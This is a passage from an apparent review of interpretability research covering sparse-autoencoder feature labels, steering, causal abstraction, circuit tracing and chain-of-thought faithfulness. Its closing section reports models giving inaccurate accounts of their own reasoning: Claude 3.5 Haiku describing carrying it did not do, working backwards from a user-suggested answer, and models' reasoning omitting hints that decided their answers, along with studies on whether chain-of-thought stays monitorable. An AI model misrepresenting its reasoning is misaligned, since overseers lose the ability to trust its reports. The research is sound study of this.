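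A failed swap does not prove that a label is wrong. A neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect numbers in an early layer or compare them in a later one, and a task that tests one role could miss the other. Vague labels are also hard to test, because the researcher must first decide what they predict. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover Italian dishes, toppings or both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

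### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Labels written from activating text can also fail causal tests because they describe only one side of a feature. In an SAE, one set of weights determines when a feature is active and another determines what it contributes. For an activation $x$, feature $i$ has strength

$$a_i=\sigma(e_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

where $e_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. The feature then adds $a_i d_i$ to the rebuilt activation, where $d_i$ is its direction. An *input-side* label describes the text on which $a_i$ is high. An *output-side* label describes what the model writes when a researcher amplifies the feature, which depends on $d_i$ and on how later layers use it. Since a language model has to turn what it has read into what should come next, the two labels will often differ.

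Some features are easy to describe only by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. It is active in contexts where such words are likely to come next, but these contexts have no simple description. To label the feature from its inputs, an explainer would have to work out what the model had computed up to that point.

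In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable the listed tokens became. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both.

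For example, a feature in layer 8 of the smaller model is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0, but amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A feature with a low output score may still have an effect, since an early feature may affect tokens that are not on its list by acting through later layers.

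Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to label features by their effects on the model's output. The first multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The second amplifies the feature on 32 short texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from either list. To test a label, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then picked the set of texts that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

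Input-side labels passed this test 49.2% of the time on residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the two output-side methods. Input-side labels were usually better at predicting what activates a feature. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results in most comparisons, but the combined labels matched the steered text only about two-thirds of the time.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

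*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that writes three statements about each feature: what activates it, what changing it promotes in the model's output, and how the two are related. DAFI scores each statement, gathers more evidence where one fails, and revises for up to ten rounds. The test of what activates the feature includes sentences just outside the label's stated scope, which penalises labels that are too broad.

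On 100 features, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' token-change method. The output comparison is uneven because DAFI revises its statements using feedback from the scores, while the older method writes one label using less than a hundredth of the tokens. The gain still suggests that many features with poor output labels could be described better with more evidence or revision.

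For 215 features, both the input and the output statements passed. Liu and colleagues judged the two meanings equivalent in only 29.3% of these. In 63.7% the meanings differed but had a sensible connection, and in the remaining 7% the researchers could not establish one. These are some of their examples:

| Text that activates the feature | Words that the intervention promotes | Relation |
|---|---|---|
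| construction materials | mortar, limestone, blocks | equivalent |
| tourism | Malibu, Kauai, Puglia | connected |
| trucks | load, freight, sleeper | connected |
| "progress" and related forms | whilst, enquiry | none established |

A language model judges whether the connection makes sense given the evidence. Its ratings correlated at about 0.8 with those of two researchers, so it is a reasonable substitute for a person. But people can also find a sensible story to connect two lists of words, so a high rating for the third statement is weaker evidence than the intervention results it is based on.

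### Predicting the effect of an intervention

If input-based labels often miss a feature's effects, a label's input-based score should be a poor guide to what steering the feature does. Paulo and colleagues tested this with an *intervention score*, which measures how much easier a label becomes to predict when the scorer reads text from the steered model instead of ordinary text. They compared interventions of equal overall strength, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat one obvious word. The usual input-based scores had a weak negative correlation with the intervention score.

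Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found a weak positive relation between how good an SAE's labels were and how well it steered. For each SAE, they measured how well the labels predicted which texts activated its features, and how well amplifying the features produced fluent, relevant text about the labelled concepts. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, which means that the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The scores are averages over many features, so they do not show whether a particular feature with a good label will steer well.

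Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, on a scale from 0 to 2. The correlation between label quality and the percentage improvement was −0.07, from which they conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. But this correlation does not show whether the best steering features have good or bad labels, because the percentage improvement depends partly on how badly an SAE steered beforehand.

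Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold, but that figure compares their filtered features with scores published by another group. In their own runs on Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Choosing features by their measured effects does help, but it improved steering less than twofold in these runs.

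Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain mathematically why observation alone can mislead. They study scores that researchers use to find the features behind a behaviour, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the model's answer. In one of their simplest examples, an activation contains two numbers that are always equal, and the rest of the model uses only the second. A probe on the first number predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but adding to that number doesn't change the output. Running the model on ordinary text would not reveal this, because the two numbers differ only when somebody intervenes.

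Their general proof covers any score calculated only from observed activations and outputs. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction along which activations never vary on ordinary text, such a score cannot determine the size or even the sign of the effect without further assumptions. The same reasoning applies to label scores, which also rely on observed activations.

The effect is not hard to estimate for someone with access to the model's weights. If $F(h)$ is the model's score for an answer and $\Delta(h)$ is the planned change to activation $h$, the approximate effect is

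$$\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)$$

Here the gradient $\nabla F(h)$, computed in one backward pass through the network, gives the rate at which $F$ changes with each number in $h$. Guo and colleagues tested these estimates on four language models. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. The probes scored low partly because they read only the last token. They therefore predicted no change for features that were inactive there, and the researchers counted these predictions as errors.

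In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation much less. The researchers picked the example after seeing their main results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Gradient estimates were good for small changes but usually failed when the researchers steered at five times a feature's maximum activation.

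Steering a feature at different strengths can also produce different kinds of effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose activating text suggests the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model wrote a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature made disclaimers less common, and at a medium strength the model sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, replacing the disclaimer with a collective "we". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the same steering can have different effects on different prompts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. Someone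 who steers a feature at one strength on a few prompts may therefore confirm a label that fails at other strengths or on other prompts.

### Are single neurons and features the wrong unit?

Huang and colleagues partly defend the labels that failed their test. If a network spreads a concept over many neurons, singling out one of them would be a mistake, because changing it may have little effect even when its label is correct.

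Work on SAE features gives this defence some support. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that ablating one feature often fails to reveal a role the feature has, and uses steering in both directions instead. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering only the features with the highest statistical scores works poorly. It suggests adding related features, since an SAE can split one concept among several features.

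Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this more directly by suppressing three Qwen features labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at the same setting sometimes produced sentences with placeholders instead of content words. To check whether this was only because the disturbance was bigger, they pushed the activation equally far in random directions. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The labels give no reason to expect that a tomato soup recipe would depend on these features. However, the disturbance was large, so the features may do something different in normal use.

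Huang and colleagues also swapped groups of neurons. Groups chosen by GPT-4's labels mostly did no better than random groups of the same size, while groups chosen by activation did much better. Some sets of neurons therefore had the expected effect but could not be found using the labels, so distributed effects cannot fully explain the labels' poor results. Using SAE features instead of neurons does not remove the problem, because many features have different input and output meanings.

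Some single neurons have clear effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to the answers, then read those neurons' existing labels. In most of the questions, scaling one neuron's activation up or down changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

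This differs from Huang and colleagues' finding that no single neuron mattered, but they started from labels and looked for effects, while Arora and colleagues started from neurons with large estimated effects and looked at their labels. Arora and colleagues also studied a newer model with a different MLP design, which they suspect makes individual neurons more useful as units. The neuron's label, "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", describes where it is active. The researchers grouped it under "say a capital", and the steering experiment supported that description of its role.

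## Can a described algorithm be matched to the network's computation?

The neurons that Arora and colleagues traced in Llama were part of a longer computation, in which the model identifies a state and then outputs its capital. To describe such a mechanism, researchers have to identify several internal representations and how each one affects the next. They can write down an algorithm and look for it in the network, or trace what contributed to one answer and then write the description.

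### Testing a stated algorithm

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain how to test a stated algorithm using a network that adds three digits. A person might add the first two and then add the third:

$$S=a+b,\qquad \text{output}=S+c$$

The researchers treat this algorithm as a *causal model*, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. They then propose an *alignment*, in which location $L_1$ in the network holds $S$ and location $L_2$ holds $c$. If changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching state in the network, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that it leaves out most of the network's detail but keeps the causes and effects.

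They test this with interchange interventions. With 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 6 as the source, one test goes as follows:

1. In the algorithm, compute the source's partial sum, 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Put 9 into the base calculation, which now gives 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
3. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the state at $L_1$.
4. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, replace the state at $L_1$ with the saved one, and check whether the output is 12.

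Other accounts of what $L_1$ holds predict other results:

| What $L_1$ holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| the sum of $a$ and $b$ | 12 |
| $a$ and $b$, not yet added | 12 |
| $a$ only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| the full total, which the output copies | 15 |
| nothing that the output uses | 6 |

An output of 12 rules out the last three, but it does not show that the network has already added $a$ and $b$ at $L_1$. If $L_1$ carries both numbers forward, the swap gives the same result. So even in this simple case, "the network adds the first two numbers and then the third" is more specific than the swap tests.

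The 1,000 possible inputs form a million pairs of base and source. If the network and the algorithm agree on every pair, for both $L_1$ and $L_2$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. For larger models, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this number to measure how faithful an algorithm is to a network. However, *Causal Abstraction* points out that if the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy. A high score is therefore informative only if many of the swaps should change the output.

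Geiger and colleagues' main case study was a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase generated the correct answers, so the researchers had a candidate algorithm to look for in the models. A model based on BERT got 88% of the hardest test items right, and one with an older design got 46%. They found that the BERT model partly matched the algorithm, while the older model did not match it at all.

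In most networks, an algorithm's variable does not correspond to a known set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes *distributed alignment search*, which searches for the variable among directions in activation space. The method rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Because the search is trained on the same kind of result that later counts as evidence, the researcher has to compute the final score on inputs that the search has not used.

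### Tracing how a model reached one answer

This test requires someone to have already thought of the right algorithm. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from one answer and traces what contributed to it. The result is an *attribution graph*, in which most nodes are features and the arrows show how strongly each feature raised or lowered others.

Tracing through MLPs is difficult because their neurons each carry many meanings. Researchers at Anthropic therefore build a *replacement model*, for which they train a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLPs with only a few features active at a time. Unlike an SAE, which rebuilds an activation, a transcoder computes an MLP's output from its input. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer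 and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model released in 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The replacement model is only a rough copy. For an 18-layer test model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The sample included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but without high confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add *error nodes*, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLPs' output. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. With these corrections, the replacement's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

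With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effects of features on one another simply add up. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, the arrow between them has the value

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

For example, a "Texas" feature with strength 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 adds 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. That feature becomes active if its incoming arrows add up to more than its threshold. The researchers then remove the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. Typically, a tenth of the nodes remain, and the share of behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20%.

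A graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. To make it readable, the researchers label features by hand and group those with similar roles into *supernodes*. The published English account describes the supernodes and the main arrows between them.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin". The researchers conclude that the model works out the state first, rather than only recalling the answer from a similar sentence it had memorised, although a shortcut to the answer operates alongside these steps.

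The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku continue with something other than a capital.

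In the most specific test, the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a representation of the state influences the choice of capital, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly the predicted city. But the test is looser than a standard interchange intervention, since the researchers chose which features to change and how strongly. Some other replacements needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new features did not represent a US state.

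These experiments support some parts of the English account better than others:

| Part of the account | Where it comes from | Test on Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| The state affects the choice of capital | arrows in the graph | activating "California" gives "Sacramento" |
| "Dallas" promotes "Texas" | arrows in the graph | suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas" |
| The name "Texas" | researchers' reading of the features | indirect, through the results of the swap |
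| Which features form a group | researchers' judgement | no separate test |
| The groups shown are enough to produce the answer | researchers' selection | none |

Lindsey and colleagues call their labels "very rough interpretations". They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. But the features in a group can have less in common than its name suggests. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so "say *during*" can only be a name for a collection that the researchers put together. Two-digit addition is a small enough domain that they could compare labels with a feature's activity on every problem, and they found that they had made numerous mistakes by labelling from example texts alone.

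The Dallas case was also selected from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Some failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. In one, the model correctly chooses "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature active on text after "(B)", but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year.

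### When the replacement works differently

The replacement model may produce the same output through different steps. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer version, one early feature replaces the whole chain. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer in the original model, a description based on that graph will omit this interaction.

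To measure such differences, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the arrows are informative. They also made equivalent changes in the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a description of a few neighbouring steps is more reliable than one of a long chain.

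Some apparent confirmations of a graph are automatic. Lindsey and colleagues usually change a feature over a range of layers and prevent the change from having indirect effects within that range. Effects on features inside the range must therefore agree with the graph's direct arrows. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's final output, such as a change to "Sacramento", because their method does not force these to agree with the graph.

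### Several explanations for one network

Even when a description passes its tests, a different description might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It can be computed in several ways, including:

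- ($a$ or $b$) and not ($a$ and $b$): check that at least one input is on, and rule out both.
- ($a$ and not $b$) or ($b$ and not $a$): check whether either input is on alone.

The algorithms always produce the same results but use different intermediate steps, so at most one of them would correctly describe a single pathway.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first ran every circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to read the neurons as logical operations consistent with their values, or about 45,500 in total. In a separate search, they tried to align the variables of two candidate algorithms with sets of neurons, and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some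 for each algorithm.

The 45,500 readings are weaker evidence of a problem than the 159 alignments. A circuit that works alone may not be the one the whole network relies on, and the readings only had to fit the values neurons take. The 159 alignments passed the causal test, but XOR has just four possible inputs apart from the noise the researchers added, so few swaps could distinguish two algorithms. In line with this, networks trained to compute several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, though the decline levelled off after four operations.

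As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. These results show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being the only one that does, though they do not show how many explanations a language model's behaviour has.

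Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any explanation that reliably helps predict or control the network is enough for those purposes, but finding out which steps the network takes requires choosing between explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest is enough. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different one.

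### Matching almost any algorithm

The problem becomes much worse if researchers may use any mapping between the algorithm and the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some mapping will then align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
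- Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Suppose a network adds $b$ and $c$ first, but a researcher wants to show that it adds $a$ and $b$ first. Since the activation still identifies all three numbers, a sufficiently complex mapping can recover them and calculate $a+b$. After a swap, it can calculate that the answer should be 12 and write back an activation that makes the network output that number. The accuracy is perfect even though the mapping, rather than the network, computed $a+b$.

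Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings. Their first task was to check whether two pairs of items are alike in being equal or unequal:

$$y=\big((x_1=x_2)=(x_3=x_4)\big)$$

A three-layer network learned this task almost perfectly. With linear mappings, two of the tested algorithms matched the network well in early layers and much less well in the third, which suggests where the network holds the intermediate results. With a ten-layer non-linear mapping, both matched almost perfectly at every layer, so the match no longer showed where those results were held. The most complex mappings also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. A third algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, probably because even the non-linear mapping was too small. The proof guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but training may not find it.

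They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompts were sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Linear mappings improved roughly in line with the model's own ability and came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training.

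These results resemble those of Heap and colleagues, who found that labels for random networks also scored well. The same comparison with a randomised copy of the model would help here, as would testing on different kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which are too simple to carry out most algorithms themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, since it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model holding a causal variable in a non-linear form. But small recurrent networks do contain such variables, so the restriction could miss real ones. It also leaves some ambiguity, because if an activation holds $a$ and $b$ along separate directions, a linear mapping can pick out $a+b$ and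 pass the swap test before the network has added them.

The other reply is to allow complex mappings but penalize their complexity. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. They recommend using linear mappings when there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise studying the trade-off.

### Faithful parts and short explanations

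Gauderis and colleagues propose a formal way to combine faithfulness with simplicity. Their standard of *compositional faithfulness* requires the description of each part to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild what that part does. If $f$ is a part of the network, $I(f)$ its description and $R$ the rebuilding step, then for every part

$$d\big(f,\;R(I(f))\big)\le\varepsilon$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the original part and the rebuilt one, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. For a part that adds two numbers, "adds its two inputs" would pass. "A mathematical function" is true but would fail, because nobody could rebuild the part from it. If every part passes, connecting the rebuilt parts in the same way also reproduces the behaviour of the whole. With approximate descriptions, small errors could still accumulate, as they do over the layers of a replacement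 model.

Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest explanation that is faithful enough. They count the length needed to describe the parts and their connections, plus the length needed to translate the parts into human concepts. This would penalise the elaborate non-linear mappings that fit random networks, because they take longer to describe, but it would give little reason to choose between two XOR circuits of nearly equal length. The length of the translation also depends on what the reader already understands, which makes it hard to measure. The proposal is theoretical, without experiments to show which explanations of a trained model it would select.

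### States that the network never normally enters

The interventions also put the network in unusual states, where an effect might depend on connections that have no role in normal processing. In the Dallas experiments, the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength, a value these features never take on ordinary text. The California swap inserted features from a prompt about Oakland into a prompt about Dallas.

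The values in an interchange intervention all come from real runs, but their combination can still be new. In the adding network, a researcher can check for this by combining the partial sum from 4, 5, 6 with the final 3 from 1, 2, 3 and comparing the resulting state with the state from running 4, 5, 3. The two should be much the same. The Dallas prompt has no equivalent input to compare against, because no true sentence places Dallas in California.

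Researchers have disagreed about how serious this is. Méloux and colleagues recount that Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations from distributed alignment search still let people predict and control the model. Both can be right, because an account may correctly predict what happens after an intervention and still be wrong about what the network does without one.

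Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the validity of interventions part of their definition of faithfulness. An explanation that assigns contributions to parts of a model has to meet two conditions:

- *Agreement.* The contributions predict the effects of interventions. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in an output score and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ the predicted change, then $|\Delta\ell-\hat{\Delta}\ell|\le\xi$ for a chosen tolerance $\xi$.
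- *Validity.* Training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create.

Ordinary training gives no assurance of validity, because it does not include states in which somebody has removed or exchanged part of an activation.

### Training models so that the interventions are valid

One remedy is to include interventions in training. *CAuSE* (2025), a paper on natural-language explanations of classifiers, uses *interchange intervention training*. This trains a network so that swapping one of its internal states has the same effect as swapping the matching variable in a second model, whereas ordinary imitation would only teach the network to give the same answers. Because the network is trained with swapped states, a later test with similar swaps does not put it into unfamiliar states.

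Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built validity into a full language model called Steerling-8B. Before training it, they used language models to produce a library of more than 33,000 concepts, each with a label and a description, and marked where these concepts occur in the training text. They then placed a concept layer between the main transformer and the step that scores possible output tokens. The score for a token $y$ is a sum:

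$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the named concepts do not account for. Suppose a token's score is 5, of which "football" contributes 3. Removing that contribution lowers the score to 2, and a researcher can predict this exactly without running the model again.

Steerling-8B is trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens. A researcher can therefore mask a word to measure its influence while keeping the model in a kind of state that occurred throughout training. For concepts, Madsen and colleagues keep changes within the range of values they have observed or sampled. These constraints seem to have reduced performance only modestly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

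A variable's contribution can be calculated exactly even if its label is inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues call this problem *concept leakage* and give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. The calculated effect of changing that variable would be correct, but "sports" would only partly describe what changed. They train the model to keep each variable close to its intended meaning and to leave little of the score to $\rho(y)$, which reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out.

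They do not claim to make the whole model understandable, and the concept layer comes after nearly all of the computation. If such a model answered the Dallas question, the layer might show that a "Texas" concept contributed to "Austin", but not how the transformer got from Dallas to Texas.

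## Do models describe their own reasoning accurately?

Tracing a computation takes researchers a lot of work, whereas a model will explain its answer to anyone who asks. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two for a small sum. Their attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the model adding 36 and 59 along two paths at once:

- *Rough size.* Features for approximate values activate one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92.
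- *Last digit.* Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate one for sums ending in 5.

Together these give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph shows no carrying. The researchers also traced the answer within that conversation and found the same features, so the difference in prompts does not explain the mismatch.

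An intervention supports the last-digit path. The features in that path are also active when the model works out the year of a journal citation from its volume number. Replacing the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" features with the "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" features changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as expected. The graph is incomplete and could have missed a carrying step, but the two paths can produce the answer without one.

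Haiku learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. Its training text contains many explanations of sums that use carrying, so learning to predict that text meant learning to write similar explanations. Its method of adding developed because training strengthened whatever made correct sums more probable. Neither process checks the explanation against the method. The researchers described the method briefly and accurately in English, so Haiku's false explanation was not due to a lack of suitable words.

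### Hints that change the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text can help produce the answer, because the model reads it as it continues writing. It can still misrepresent where a step came from. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and multiply it by 5. They suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph shows Haiku working backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps led to those instead. On an easier problem requiring the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the graph.

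Most tests of written reasoning examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers add a hint to the prompt, check whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and found that models' reasoning could consistently omit a hint that had determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length and found that their reasoning mentioned the hints they used in only a minority of cases.

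*CRoS* (2026), which tries to train more faithful reasoning, shows how such a score works. It uses questions that the model answers correctly without help and adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The score is

$$\frac{\text{answers that switch to the hinted one, with reasoning that acknowledges the hint}}{\text{answers that switch to the hinted one}}$$

The model could answer the questions without the hint, so if it switches to the hinted answer, the hint is probably the reason. The model is also unlikely to guess that answer, because the questions are open-ended.

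In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) ran a related test on explanations that small open models write after answering. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a statement that an expert had concluded a particular wrong option was correct. The model then had to explain why it chose that option.

| Model | Increase in choosing the hinted option | Explanations that credit the hint | Same, where the model had followed the hint |
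|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | 1.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | 0.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | 3.12% |

Qwen3-8B's explanations cited the expert more often when the model had not followed the hint (16.7%) than when it had. When it had not, the test gave it the hinted answer to explain, so those explanations did not describe the model's own choice. The mention rates may be low partly because the explanations stopped after 48 tokens. A manual search found eight mentions that the automatic count had missed, and seven of them were cut off just before naming the expert. Even so, the explanations almost never mentioned a hint that decided most answers.

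Another kind of test changes the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Claude models in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after the researchers delete half the steps, the answer probably did not depend on those steps. But reasoning can affect the answer and still be misleading. In the cosine problem, changing the written 0.8 would probably change the final answer, because the model multiplies that number by 5. This would show that the model uses the step, but would not reveal that the step came from the user's suggestion.

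Whether a hint shows up in a model's reasoning depends on whether the model must write something down to use it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared two kinds of hint on eleven models. A simple hint states the answer in a block of metadata. A complex hint gives a calculation whose result is the answer, with letters standing for numbers. The study replicated an earlier finding that reasoning remains informative when a model must write out a calculation to use the hint. This is reassuring for tasks a model can't do without writing, but less so for short calculations such as 36 + 59, and a more capable model can presumably do more without writing.

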